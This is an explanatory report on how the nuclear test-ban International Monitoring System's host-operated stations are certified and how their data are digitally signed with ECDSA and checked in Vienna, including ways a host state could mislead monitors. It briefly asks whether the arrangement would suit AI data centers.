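# Host-operated stations and data authentication in the nuclear test-ban monitoring system, and whether the arrangement would suit AI data centers

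## The test-ban monitoring network and the problem of a dishonest host

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) prohibits all nuclear explosions, military or civil. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996, and it opened for signature two weeks later. To check compliance, the treaty provides for a worldwide network of sensors, the International Monitoring System (IMS). Its facilities are in 89 host countries and send their data to a centre in Vienna.

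Each host owns and runs its own stations, and some hosts are states that the network exists to monitor. Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, hosts 32 of the 337 planned facilities. Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organisation in Vienna, told Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* ("It worries me when states allow a return to nuclear testing") that Russia operates the stations on its territory and sends their data to Vienna. Other states therefore need a reason other than trust in Russia to believe Russian data, and Russia needs the same for American data. The same problem would arise if the operators of AI data centers ran the sensors that monitor them.

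### A treaty not yet in force

Article I of the *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (CTBTO, 2022) commits each party not to carry out any nuclear explosion, to prevent nuclear explosions anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, and not to encourage or take part in anyone else's. The ban covers nuclear explosions of any size (CTBTO, *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat*, 2025).

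The treaty takes effect 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it. These states took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, where the final negotiations took place, and had nuclear power or research reactors at about that time. Tonga's ratification in July 2026 brought the totals to 188 signatures and 179 ratifications (Persico, 2026, *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle*), but Tonga is not one of the 44. The treaty still lacks ratifications from nine of them. According to the Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

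The body in Vienna is "provisional" because the treaty has not entered into force. Entry into force would create a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) with a Technical Secretariat. Until then, the signatory states have a Preparatory Commission, which they set up in November 1996 and which already publishes under the name CTBTO. Its staff, the Provisional Technical Secretariat (here "the secretariat"), started work in March 1997. The secretariat must have the monitoring system ready on the day the treaty takes effect, so it builds the network and runs it on a trial basis.

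The treaty provides for on-site inspections to settle doubtful cases, in which a team searches the suspected location for evidence. No state can request one until the treaty enters into force. For now, governments that suspect a test must rely on the network's records and their own intelligence.

### Sensors on land, in the sea and in the air

The network uses four technologies because an explosion produces different signals depending on where it happens. The descriptions here follow *CTBTO* (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, 2012), a handbook chapter written largely by the secretariat's staff.

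- A seismic station measures the motion of the ground, either with one set of seismometers or with an array of them, which brings weak signals out of the noise. Primary stations send their data continuously, while auxiliary stations send only the stretches that Vienna requests.
- Six of the hydroacoustic stations have underwater microphones in a layer of the ocean that carries sound over long distances. The other five are seismometers on steep-sided islands, which pick up the sound after it has turned into ground motion at the shore, a cheaper method and a less effective one.
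- An infrasound station measures tiny changes in air pressure at frequencies mostly too low for people to hear. It has at least four sensors a short distance apart, so that analysts can work out the direction a signal came from.
- A radionuclide station pumps at least 12,000 cubic metres of air a day through a filter and measures the radiation from the particles it traps; half of the stations are also to test the air for radioactive xenon, a gas that can leak from an underground cavity. This is the only one of the four technologies that can confirm that an explosion was nuclear.

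Sixteen laboratories remeasure selected samples from the radionuclide stations. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the state of the network at the end of 2025. "Certified" means that the secretariat has found that a facility meets the technical requirements. The bottom row gives the total for stations and laboratories.

| Facility | Planned | Certified, 31 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic stations | 50 | 45 |
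| Auxiliary seismic stations | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic stations | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound stations | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide stations | 80 | 73 |
| Radionuclide laboratories | 16 | 14 |
| Total | 337 | 307 |

Eight more stations were complete but not yet certified, two were under construction, and work had not started on another 13. Progress is now slow. The secretariat certified one new station in 2025, an infrasound station in China.

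### One record, from the ground to a national centre

A primary seismic station of the simpler type has a single seismometer, which converts ground motion into electrical signals in three directions: vertical, north–south and east–west. A digitiser samples each signal at least 40 times a second and attaches the time, which must be accurate to within a hundredth of a second. The station's computer packs up to ten seconds of data into a frame. The station signs the frame digitally and adds a short report on its own condition, including whether its clock is synchronised and whether the lid or door of the equipment vault is open.

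The frame then travels over the Global Communications Infrastructure, a closed network of satellite, cellular, internet and land links that the secretariat maintains. The treaty allows the frame to go straight to Vienna or through a National Data Centre (NDC), a state's own centre for sending, receiving and analysing IMS data. Under the technical requirements, the frame must arrive within five minutes, and the station or the NDC must store at least seven days' data in case the link fails.

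The secretariat's International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna receives the frame, then checks, analyses and distributes the data. Its software searches the record for signals that stand out from the background, estimates when each one arrived and from which direction, and looks for signals at other stations that could have the same source. If several signals are consistent with one source, the IDC uses them to estimate a preliminary place and time for the event. It then requests data for the matching period from auxiliary seismic stations within 30 degrees (roughly 3,300 kilometres) of that place and from others likely to have detected the event. Human analysts review the result and publish it in a bulletin.

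The IDC also screens out events that look natural. Its most effective test compares two measures of an event's size, one from waves that travel through the Earth (body waves) and one from waves that travel along its surface. An explosion produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake with body waves of the same strength.

The treaty's protocol leaves the final judgement on the nature of any event to the states, so the IDC does not declare that somebody has tested a weapon. The protocol also gives all states equal access to the raw data and the bulletins. An NDC in Oslo or Tokyo can therefore take the original 400 numbers, repeat the analysis with its own methods and disagree with the IDC. Not every government can do this. CTBTO reports that the secretariat helped Somalia and Latvia set up NDCs in 2025 and has been supplying equipment to others.

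Many parties may want to work from the raw data, so each needs a way to check that its copy matches what the station sent. The IDC's bulletin cannot provide this check, because the IDC produced it from the same data.

### Hashes, keys and signatures

Digital signatures meet this need, and the idea takes four terms to explain.

A *hash* is a short string of digits that a computer calculates from a longer piece of data by a fixed, public procedure. The same data always give the same hash, but changing one of the 400 numbers from 1,204 to 1,203 gives a completely different one. With a good procedure, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second set of data with the same hash, so the hash can be used to check whether data match the original.

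A *private key* is a very large number that the signer keeps secret. The *public key* is a second number, calculated from the private key, which the signer can hand out freely. Working out the private key from the public one would take more computing power than anyone has.

A signer's device creates a *digital signature* by combining the hash of some data with the private key. The recipient recalculates the hash from the data received and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches it. The check fails if even one digit of the data has changed or if a different private key made the signature. Running the check doesn't require the private key, so every state can do it without gaining the ability to forge signatures.

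At an IMS station, the private key sits in a tamper-resistant hardware device. If the signature check succeeds, according to Coyne and colleagues, the recipient knows that the station's private key signed the data and that the data have not changed since. The data travel in readable form beside the signature because all parties must be able to use them. A valid signature does not show that the data were true when the device signed them, so data from a seismometer standing on a rubber mat would still carry valid signatures.

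### Four ways for a host to mislead

A host that wanted to conceal a test has the station on its own soil, employs or contracts the people who look after it, and may own the NDC that passes on its data. Article IV of the treaty forbids parties to interfere with the verification system, but that article is not yet binding, and a prohibition does not detect its own breach. There are four things such a host could do:

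- (a) alter the data after the station has recorded them;
- (b) interfere with the sensor or its surroundings, so that the record is false from the start;
- (c) withhold data;
- (d) act where the sensor cannot see.

Signing the data at the source directly addresses only (a). A week or more of data may sit in storage at the host's own NDC, where a technician could shrink the amplitudes for the two minutes that matter or paste in a quiet stretch from the night before. Without signatures, a mismatch with other stations might be almost the only evidence of tampering available to analysts in Vienna. If the frames are signed, edited ones fail verification on arrival, provided that the device signs the numbers before the host can access them and the host cannot make the device sign numbers of its choosing.

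The signature does not protect against (b), because the device signs whatever reaches it. A host could run heavy machinery beside the seismometer vault until a faint signal disappeared in the noise, or feed a radionuclide station already filtered air. The reports on the vault lid would show that someone had opened the vault, but not that someone had parked a generator next to it.

If a host chooses (c), the IDC in Vienna has nothing to test. In the newer of the two data formats, each frame carries a sequence number, so the IDC can see that frames are missing but not why. Gaps are also common among honest hosts. Primary seismic stations are required to deliver at least 98 per cent of the expected data, but by CTBTO's figures the certified primary stations averaged 87.82 per cent in 2024 and the hydroacoustic stations 84.52 per cent. A power failure at a moment that suited the host would therefore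 not look very unusual.

The last possibility, (d), requires no tampering. During the negotiations, delegates compared designs for the network by how well each would detect an explosion of one kiloton, the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT. Coyne and colleagues describe this figure as illustrative, and the network can detect some smaller explosions. But the figure shaped the number of stations and their sensitivity, while the treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size. A sufficiently small explosion would break the treaty even though every station reported correctly, with valid signatures and no gaps. The Korea Times reports that President Trump has accused Russia and China of carrying out tests, and that both deny it. If any such test was too small for the sensors to register, authentic data from Russian and Chinese stations could not show whether it took place.

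## What the host operates and what the secretariat certifies

How easily a host could do any of these four things depends partly on who controls the station from day to day. Article IV(17) of the treaty places the whole network "under the authority of the Technical Secretariat", but the states "hosting or otherwise taking responsibility for" each facility own and operate it. A state may run a station outside its own territory, and a host need not be a party to the treaty.

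### Access, changes and non-interference

Article IV(14) requires the secretariat to supervise and coordinate the network, ensure that it operates in line with the operational manuals, and report on its performance. Each of the four monitoring technologies has its own manual, which contains the detailed technical requirements. Working Group B, the signatory states' committee on verification, approved near-final drafts in 2009 and 2010, according to CTBTO's (2013) history of the secretariat. Only the first conference of the parties after entry into force can approve the final versions, so for now the secretariat certifies stations against drafts.

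Under Part I(4) of the CTBTO protocol, a host must give the secretariat authority to enter a station to check the equipment and communication links. The host must also agree to change equipment and operating procedures where needed to meet agreed requirements. The right of access covers only the station and its links, not the host's other activities nearby. Part I(4) sets no notice period or minimum number of visits, and it leaves the changes to the host.

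Part I(5) leaves the details to a separate agreement with each host, now called a facility agreement. The secretariat sent drafts to all 66 states where it had scheduled work for 1997 and 1998. It soon recognised that negotiations would take time, so as a temporary measure it exchanged diplomatic notes with hosts that allowed its staff to enter the country and start work. The early programme was delayed because, for some primary seismic stations, notes had not been exchanged or permission to upgrade the station had not been given.

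A facility agreement takes effect only when the host has ratified it. *The IMS Infrasound Network* (Marty, 2019), a handbook chapter by a CTBTO specialist, explains that some hosts have started building before ratification. More recently the agreement has tended to come first, because many of the remaining stations face political or legal obstacles.

The treaty's ban on interference, in Article IV(6), is "without prejudice to" a state's right to protect sensitive installations, activities and locations unrelated to the treaty. According to *Article IV*, an American commentary available from the Federation of American Scientists, this reservation allows a state to protect unrelated information and places. If a host turned technicians away from a station beside a naval base during an exercise, it could cite the reservation, and the secretariat could reply that the visit concerned only the station.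 Paragraph 6 does not settle who would be right.

### Who pays

Under Article IV(19), the organisation in Vienna pays nearly all the costs of primary seismic, hydroacoustic, infrasound and radionuclide stations. It pays to establish or upgrade each station, to operate and maintain it, and to send the data to the IDC. The operating costs expressly include physical security, where appropriate, and the agreed procedures for authenticating data, so a host does not have to pay for the equipment that lets other states check its data.

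The organisation pays for fewer things at auxiliary seismic stations. Under Article IV(20), it pays for sending and authenticating their data, upgrading them to the required standard, and establishing a new station where no suitable one exists. The article does not list routine operation and maintenance, so the host generally pays for them.

A host may also build or upgrade a station with its own money. Under Article IV(22), it can then recover the cost through a lower contribution to the organisation's budget. The reduction cannot exceed half of the state's contribution in any one year, but it can be spread over several years.

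The CTBTO Preparatory Commission's *Report of Working Group B to the Second Session* (1997) gives a first estimate of the costs of the whole verification programme: 130 to 140 million US dollars in remaining investment, 50 million a year in running costs, and another 30 to 40 million a year for the secretariat's verification staff.

### Why the stations stayed in national hands

The negotiating record contains little argument about who should own the ground stations. *Unfinished Business*, a history of the negotiations from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes three major disputes over the monitoring network, none of them about ownership. They concerned China's wish for satellites and sensors for electromagnetic pulses, the amount of analysis that the IDC should do, and a late Russian demand for more monitoring near the nuclear powers' test sites. The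 American commentary restates Article IV(17) without giving a reason for it, so the reasons have to be inferred from the circumstances in which the delegates worked.

Many of the stations already existed. Countries had already set up some of the primary seismic stations, and most of the auxiliary ones belonged to national or academic facilities that states would continue to fund wholly or in part. An organisation that insisted on owning its stations would have had to take these over or build duplicates. Exchanging data from national stations was also a familiar idea. In earlier talks between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, the Americans had pressed for continuous data from "National Seismic Stations" on American and Soviet soil, according to a draft official paper, *CTB Negotiations*.

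Governments also differed on whether they wanted a station. Some worried about the expense and inconvenience, or about having one near a sensitive facility. Others wanted one because they hoped for a larger part in international research. Host ownership suited both groups because the host kept control of the site and acquired a good instrument. It also fitted Article IV(2), which requires verification to respect sovereignty and to be as unintrusive as its purpose allows.

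China and Russia each proposed an alternative that would not have needed a host state. China wanted a network of internationally funded satellites, which most delegations considered far too expensive. Russia wanted three specially equipped aircraft that could sample the air after a suspicious event, in place of some of the radionuclide stations. Other delegations asked who would own, equip and fly the aircraft and train the crews. Russia eventually gave up the idea in exchange for moving two seismic stations closer to the American and Chinese test sites.

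The evidence suggests that host operation was adopted because it made use of what already existed and was easier for governments to accept. Calling it a considered answer to cheating would overstate the record.

### Who runs a station

The host state usually designates the station operator, which may be a government agency, a scientific institute or a contractor. Some of the older seismic stations belonged to universities. Whoever the operator is, the treaty's duties fall on the state. When Working Group B planned an inventory of existing stations in 1997, it therefore wanted formal contacts between the secretariat, the host government and each station's operator. Until those existed, the secretariat could get information on some stations only informally.

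Norway uses a scientific institute, NORSAR, to operate its stations. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, traces the institute's work back to a large seismic array in south-eastern Norway (station code NOA). The US Defense Department's research agency paid for the array because the local geology was good for recording Soviet tests. A Norwegian defence research establishment built it between 1968 and 1970, and Norwegian scientists have run it since. In 1999 Norway's parliament made NORSAR the country's NDC, responsible for setting up and operating the IMS stations on Norwegian territory. NORSAR also advises the government on whether other states are complying with the treaty, so it has its own reasons to want good data. Marty finds more generally that the stations with the best data are often those whose operators work closely with an NDC or a research institute.

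The organisation that builds a station may be different from the one that runs it. A host can build the station itself, or the secretariat can buy the equipment and hire somebody to install it. Under Working Group B's plan for 1997, the secretariat would acquire and install equipment for 18 seismic stations and one hydroacoustic station, if necessary through government bodies, scientific institutions or private companies. The host owns the station in either case under Article IV(17).

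The United States uses a national laboratory as an intermediary between its station operators and the secretariat in Vienna. According to *Station Configuration Management* (Rembold, 2011), the Defense Department asked Sandia National Laboratories in 1998 to make sure that all 37 American stations met Working Group B's specifications and to coordinate their certification. In 2003 Sandia also became the stations' configuration manager, so every change to a station's equipment or set-up goes through it. When Rembold wrote, a Lockheed Martin subsidiary ran Sandia for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons.

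### From site survey to certification

According to Marty, the host of an infrasound station first proposes several locations, which the secretariat assesses in a site survey. A good location is sheltered from wind, preferably by dense forest, and is far from steady sources of low-frequency sound such as dams and surf. It must also be secure and have room for reliable power and communications. The secretariat approves the position of each sensor and of the central building that collects the data.

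The approved site may be some distance from the coordinates in the treaty, many of which turned out to be wrong. When it is, Working Group B examines the technical case for the move, and the Preparatory Commission decides whether to allow it. Most infrasound stations have moved by no more than a few tenths of a degree, but by 2017 the change exceeded 100 kilometres for 11 of them and was about 1,500 kilometres for two.

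A station's site limits what it can detect, even if it is well equipped. The British station I49GB stands on a windy oceanic island without vegetation, and Marty attributes its very limited contribution to the network mostly to background noise. The Australian station I06AU is also on a remote island, but it stands in dense forest and is much quieter.

The next step is to install the station's sensors, power, communications and tamper protection. Working Group B's initial requirements called for digitisers and signing devices in tamper-protected housings, and for tamper detectors on vaults, boreholes and enclosures.

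The station then goes through testing and evaluation, usually for six months to a year, to show that it works reliably and meets the specifications. Once the secretariat concludes that the station is ready, or the host notifies it that the station is ready, the secretariat decides whether to certify it. The secretariat must be satisfied with the site, equipment and infrastructure, but it sometimes certifies a station that only "substantially" meets the specifications. After certification, the IDC brings the station's data into its regular operations.

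For an American station, much of this examination takes place before anybody arrives from Vienna. Rembold lists the following steps, which apply both to certification and to later changes:

1. The station operator sends its documentation to Sandia, which measures the performance of the sensors and digitisers in its own laboratory (except for radionuclide stations).
2. A US configuration board approves the plan.
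3. Sandia submits the installation plan or change request to the secretariat.
4. Sandia's staff visit the station. They inspect it against the documentation, test the equipment and calculate its sensitivity. They also alter the station's operation and check the resulting data.
5. Sandia prepares the certification documents and sends them to the secretariat.
6. The secretariat's staff make their own visit, which Sandia coordinates, and write a formal report. Sandia submits the American response.

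This gives the secretariat a technically strong partner and saves it work, but many of the measurements in the file then come from a laboratory of the host state. The secretariat can check them through its own visit and the data arriving in Vienna.

### The technical requirements

Working Group B set minimum requirements for each type of station in 1997. The table gives some of them for three technologies.

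| Requirement | Primary seismic | Hydroacoustic (underwater microphones) | Infrasound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies recorded | 0.02–16 Hz | 1–100 Hz | 0.02–4 Hz |
| Samples per second | at least 40 | at least 240 | at least 10 |
| Largest clock error | 10 milliseconds | 10 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |
| Calibration | within 5% in amplitude and 5° in phase | within 1 decibel | within 5% in amplitude |
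| Data reaching the IDC over a year | at least 98% | at least 98% | at least 98% |

Radionuclide stations work on a slower cycle. A station collects particles on a filter for 24 hours, lets short-lived natural radioactivity decay for up to 24 hours, and then measures the filter for at least 20 hours. It must report within three days and deliver at least 95 per cent of its data. It may not be out of action for more than seven days in a row or 15 days in a year.

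The Norwegian seismic array NOA became the first certified facility in the network in 2000. It originally had 22 groups of instruments spread over an area 110 kilometres across. Each group had six seismometers for rapid vertical motion and one for slow motion in three directions. The Americans reduced the array's size in 1976.

An array like this detects weak signals by shifting each seismometer's record to allow for the time the wave took to cross the array, then adding the records together. This works only if the clocks agree and the sensor positions are accurate, so the requirements allow at most one millisecond of difference between the array's clocks and one metre of error in the sensors' relative positions. At least 80 per cent of the array's elements must be working for it to count as capable of its mission.

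Working Group B also made allowances for older arrays designed, like NOA, to record distant events. Their single-direction sensors may take 20 samples a second instead of 40, and need to cover frequencies only up to 8 Hz. The minimum number of sensors applies only to new arrays. Existing auxiliary stations received a larger concession, as they could qualify for certification with 90 per cent of their data instead of 98. Certified seismic stations may therefore have met rather different standards.

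The secretariat has since tightened what counts as delivered data. Under the draft infrasound manual that Marty describes, runs of zeros or constant values no longer count towards the 98 per cent requirement, nor do unauthenticated data or data from a site where somebody has tampered with the equipment.

### Changes after certification

Equipment wears out and becomes obsolete, so a station changes after the secretariat certifies it. After a major upgrade, the secretariat revalidates the station, which means examining it again with procedures similar to those for certification and deciding whether it still meets the specifications.

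Upgrading a station is often harder than building a new one, because the data must keep flowing. A station that has to deliver 98 per cent of its data can lose only about seven days of data a year. Operators can replace the elements of an array one at a time, so that enough of them are always working. They can also build the new station beside the old one and switch over after testing it, or install a temporary station to fill the gap.

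The Australian infrasound station I07AU had an upgrade of this kind in 2013. It received new systems for reducing wind noise, and one of its sensors was moved. The number of signals it detected stayed about the same, but its estimates of their direction became more precise.

Marty acknowledges that operators sometimes make minor equipment upgrades or change settings without anyone retesting all of the station's capabilities. He gives this as one reason stations lose data, so his concern is reliability rather than deception. Still, a certified station may differ in small ways from the one the secretariat examined.

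Under Article IV(28) of the treaty, a party can also ask the secretariat to certify one of its national stations outside the network as a "cooperating national facility" and to arrange authentication of its data. The party pays for this, and the Executive Council, the future organisation's governing body, must agree before the secretariat formally designates the station. The secretariat must also revalidate the certification as appropriate.

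### The operator's contract

After certification, the secretariat can pay for a station's operation and maintenance under a contract for post-certification activities. The UN (1998) catalogues a model arrangement for such activities between the secretariat and the host state. It could be an exchange of letters, a memorandum of understanding or a full agreement.

The agenda of a November 2026 course, CTBTO's *Technical Training for Station Managers of IMS stations Operating under PCA contracts*, gives an idea of what the contracts now involve. ("PCA" stands for post-certification activities.) The managers are to learn which operation and maintenance work a contract covers, what their own responsibilities are, and how to have the contract changed, and they will practise drawing up a contract proposal. The agenda also covers the secretariat's purchasing rules, support for unscheduled maintenance,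 the procedure for configuration changes, and formal reports to the secretariat.

Marty describes the corresponding duties under the draft manual. An operator must carry out preventive maintenance, find and repair faults quickly, and meet the requirements for the availability, quality and security of the data. The operator and the secretariat must both watch for unusual signals, such as spikes or constant values, and tell each other when they find any. The operator must then fix the problem.

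According to Marty, the secretariat contacts operators more often about missing data than about poor data, unless the poor data noticeably affect the IDC's results. Some operators do not check data quality regularly. The secretariat relies on its reporting system to identify the causes of failures, though the system was not designed for that, and it often cannot tell whether a device failed by itself or because of outside factors such as the weather or misuse.

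### What the secretariat knows after it leaves

When the secretariat certifies a station, it has evidence that the site was suitable, that the equipment met its specifications and that the station ran reliably for some months. The operator still has physical access to the station after certification. It would therefore have more opportunity to lower a sensor's sensitivity, or replace the sensor with a worse one, than staff in Vienna would have to observe the change.

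The secretariat can still notice some changes from a distance. Part I(23) of the protocol requires the IDC to monitor the condition of the stations continuously and to notify those responsible immediately when performance falls below the agreed level. Infrasound stations all over the world also record a faint, continual sound from interacting ocean waves, and Marty suggests using it to assess how well a station is working. At I07AU, the recorded directions of this sound became visibly less scattered after the 2013 upgrade. A decline in performance might show up in the same way, though the recordings alone would not show whether the operator had caused it deliberately. To find out, the secretariat would have to send somebody to inspect the equipment, and until the treaty enters into force, the secretariat's access depends on what it has agreed with the host.

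## How data are signed at the station and checked in Vienna

Between visits, staff in Vienna depend on the data a station sends, so they need to know that what they receive is what the station recorded. The station registers a key, then signs every frame with it, and the IDC and the NDCs check the signatures.

The idea of signing station data is as old as the treaty. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), a Sandia report, considered the effects of authenticating data at various places in the network, or not at all. It recommended public-key signatures for treaties with many parties, and authentication at every critical station. Sandia's *Data surety demonstrations* (1998) reported that signing in hardware was feasible in both a new system and a refitted one. The refit mattered because many stations already existed.

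### Registering a key

A station keeps its private key in a tamper-resistant device called a *signing token*, which may be a card inside the digitiser or in the station's computer. Recipients need to know which station the matching public key belongs to, so a *certificate authority* signs a short record, the *certificate*, that ties the key to the station. The secretariat runs the certificate authority for the IMS.

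Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) outlines the registration, and a British instrument maker's manual, Güralp Systems' *CD1.1 Tools for CMG-EAMs and CMG-DCMs with Platinum firmware* (2010), supplies the details at the station's end:

1. The token generates a private key and a public key. Nobody can read the private key out of the token.
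2. The operator reads out the public key and puts it into a certificate request with the station's name.
3. The operator sends the request to the certificate authority through the secretariat's secure web portal.
4. The authority signs the request, which makes it a certificate, and puts the certificate in an online directory.
5. The IDC and the NDCs retrieve the certificate, and the station starts to sign with the new key.

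The request contains little information. The *SMConsole Version 1.01 User Guide* (2005), from the Canadian manufacturer Nanometrics, lists the entries for a computer in a station's central building: a name such as CF-01-02 (the second workstation in the first central facility), "CTBTO" as the organisation, "IMS" as the unit and the station's code as the locality. At that time, operators e-mailed the request to the CTBTO.

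An ordinary request of this kind does not show that the key came from a token. A host could generate a key pair on a laptop, keep a copy of the private key and submit the public key. The secretariat would need some other assurance, such as having its own staff present when the token generates the keys.

Signatory states nominate "PKI operators" to register keys. (PKI stands for public key infrastructure, a system of keys, certificates and authorities.) CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* announced a three-day course for them in April 2026 on generating key pairs, submitting certificate requests, and retrieving and installing the certificates.

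The station signs the data, and the secretariat signs the certificates. As long as the private key exists only in the token, nobody in Vienna can produce a frame with the station's signature. However, the secretariat controls the register that recipients rely on to attribute signatures to the station. If a key is missing from the register, recipients have no recognised way to attribute its signatures to the station, even if they are mathematically valid. An authority that entered a false key could make forged data look genuine, which is one reason control of the keys has been disputed.

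### Building and signing a frame

Stations that send data continuously use the CD1.1 format, the newer of the two mentioned earlier. Nanometrics' *NmxToCD11 Version 1.12 User Guide* (2005) describes how one manufacturer's equipment produces it. Each frame contains a *channel subframe* for each stream of measurements, so a seismometer that records motion in three directions fills three subframes.

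A subframe holds the samples, the time of the first sample, details of the instrument, and a status field with the station's report on its own condition. In Güralp's equipment, the report covers the main power, the clock and the vault, and flags clock errors above a set threshold, normally a millisecond.

The token signs a hash of the subframe, and the station's equipment attaches the signature and a number that identifies the key. The hash covers the whole subframe, so a host who later changed the status field or the samples would invalidate the signature.

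Signatures add little to the volume of data. In the Nanometrics system of 2005, each signature took up 40 bytes. Ten seconds of uncompressed data from one channel, at 40 samples a second and four bytes a sample, take up 1,600 bytes, so the signature adds 2.5 per cent. A station with three channels produces 8,640 ten-second frames a day and has to sign each channel in every frame, which comes to 25,920 signatures.

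Güralp's software never sends an unsigned frame once the operator has switched authentication on. If the token fails, the software stops sending data, so a faulty token can reduce the station's data availability.

### The equations

Sandia lists the *Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm* (ECDSA) as the network's signature standard, along with the SHA-2 family of hash functions. ECDSA works with points on a curve y² = x³ + ax + b. The coordinates are whole numbers, and all arithmetic on them keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime p.

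A fixed rule for "adding" two points on the curve gives another point on it. Multiplying a point G by a whole number k means adding k copies of G together. A computer can do this quickly even when k has 77 digits. Nobody knows a practical way to find k from G and kG on a well-chosen curve of that size.

The curve, the starting point G and the prime number n are public. n is the smallest number of copies of G that add up to the curve's zero point. "Mod n" means the remainder after division by n. The private key d is a random whole number between 1 and n − 1, and the public key is the point Q = dG.

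To sign a subframe m, the station's equipment does the following:

1. Calculate z, the hash of m read as a whole number. (If the hash has more binary digits than n, only the leftmost ones count.)
2. Choose a new secret random number k between 1 and n − 1.
3. Calculate the point (x₁, y₁) = kG.
4. Calculate r = x₁ mod n.
5. Calculate s = k⁻¹(z + rd) mod n, where k⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k, mod n.

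The signature is the pair (r, s). If r or s turns out to be zero, the equipment starts again with another k.

A recipient has m, the signature and the public key Q. The recipient first makes sure that r and s both lie between 1 and n − 1, and then continues:

1. Calculate z from the subframe as received.
2. Calculate w = s⁻¹ mod n.
3. Calculate u₁ = zw mod n and u₂ = rw mod n.
4. Calculate the point (x₂, y₂) = u₁G + u₂Q.
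5. Accept the signature only if x₂ mod n = r. (If step 4 gives the zero point, reject it.)

The check works because Q = dG, so the point in step 4 equals w(z + rd)G. Rearranging the equation for s gives k = w(z + rd) mod n. The recipient therefore computes kG, the point the signer used, without learning k or d.

The token has to use a new number k for each signature. If it used the same k for two subframes with hashes z₁ and z₂, both signatures would have the same r, and anyone could calculate k = (z₁ − z₂)(s₁ − s₂)⁻¹ mod n and then the private key d = (s₁k − z₁)r⁻¹ mod n. With 25,920 signatures a day, a token with a poor source of random numbers would be a serious weakness. Sandia's list of standards also includes FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic hardware and software.

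### One changed sample

Suppose the vertical channel of a frame contains 400 samples, and somebody at the host's NDC changes the 217th from 1,204 to 1,203. Real signatures use numbers too long to follow by hand, so this example uses a tiny curve, y² = x³ + 2x + 2 with p = 17. The starting point is G = (5, 1), and n = 19. The private key is d = 7, so the public key is Q = 7G = (0, 6).

Suppose the hash of the original subframe is z = 10 and the token randomly generates k = 5. Then kG = (9, 16), so r = 9. The inverse of 5 is 4, because 4 × 5 = 20 leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 19. The value of s is the remainder after dividing 4 × (10 + 9 × 7) = 292 by 19, which is 7. The signature is (9, 7).

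The altered subframe has a different hash, say 3. Its signature is still (9, 7), because the person who changed the sample lacks the private key needed to make a new one.

| Step in the check | Original subframe | Altered subframe |
|---|---|---|
| Sample 217 | 1,204 | 1,203 |
| Hash, z | 10 | 3 |
| w = 7⁻¹ mod 19 | 11 | 11 |
| u₁ = zw mod 19 | 15 | 14 |
| u₂ = rw mod 19 | 4 | 4 |
| u₁G + u₂Q | (9, 16) | (3, 1) |
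| First coordinate, to compare with r = 9 | 9: valid | 3: not valid |

A forged subframe could pass by chance on a curve this small, as one with a hash of 16 would. With 256-bit numbers, the chance that a given wrong hash passes is roughly one in 10⁷⁷.

The failed check shows that the subframe has changed, but not which sample changed or by how much, so the recipient cannot repair the data. The other two channels in the frame still pass, because each has its own signature. If the station has also signed the whole frame, that signature fails too.

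### Checking the certificate and the signature

A recipient has to establish that the public key is the right one before using it:

1. Read the key's identifying number from the frame and find the matching certificate.
2. Use the certificate authority's own public key to check its signature on the certificate.
3. Make sure that the certificate was valid at the time of the data and does not appear on the *revocation list*, in which the authority publishes the certificates it has withdrawn.
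4. Check the signature on the data with the public key in the certificate.

The authority revokes a token's certificate when the token is lost, stolen or replaced. If an operator replaces a token on 3 May and the authority revokes the old certificate from that date, recipients can still verify the April data in their archives, but they will reject a frame dated 4 May that carries the old token's signature. Somebody with the old token could still sign a frame and date it to April, but the frame would conflict with the April data that Vienna already holds.

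According to Sandia, the IDC does not use data with a failed signature to detect events. Altered data are therefore, in effect, missing. A host who edited two minutes of a record would lose twelve frames, and anyone who checked the signatures would know which frames had failed.

A signature can fail because a certificate has expired or an identifying number is wrong, so a failure does not prove cheating. Miljanovic, Marty and colleagues at the secretariat wrote in *Improvements to the Standard Station Interface (SSI) software* (2019) that the existing way of handling keys and certificates often caused problems when stations were set up. Staff in Vienna would have to rule out such causes before treating a batch of failures as suspicious.

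Every NDC can check signatures, but not all necessarily do. According to its 2010 manual, Güralp's receiving software accepted signed frames but could not check the signatures. A centre that relied on this software alone would have stored the signatures without learning whether they were valid.

### Replayed and missing frames

The signed subframe includes the time of its first sample, so a host cannot pass off old data as new. Suppose a host planned a test for 03:00 on Tuesday and saved ten quiet seconds from 03:00 on Monday to send again during the test. If the host left the time alone, the signature would still be valid, but the IDC would receive the Monday data twice and have a gap on Tuesday. If the host changed the time, the hash would change and the signature check would fail.

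The receiving software can use the sequence numbers to spot missing frames and request them from the station. If frames 10,481 and 10,483 arrive, for example, it can ask for 10,482. CD1.1 has special frames for acknowledging what has arrived and requesting what has not. The station then sends the missing frames from its stored data. After a long break in the link, Nanometrics' software sends the stored frames newest first, and the recipient uses the time stamps to put them back in order.

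In the Nanometrics system, the digitiser builds and signs each subframe, including its time stamp. A program on the station's computer then assembles the frames and numbers them. Somebody who controlled that computer could drop ten seconds of data before the program numbered the frame, leaving no gap in the sequence numbers. The time stamps would still reveal the loss, because no signed data would cover those ten seconds.

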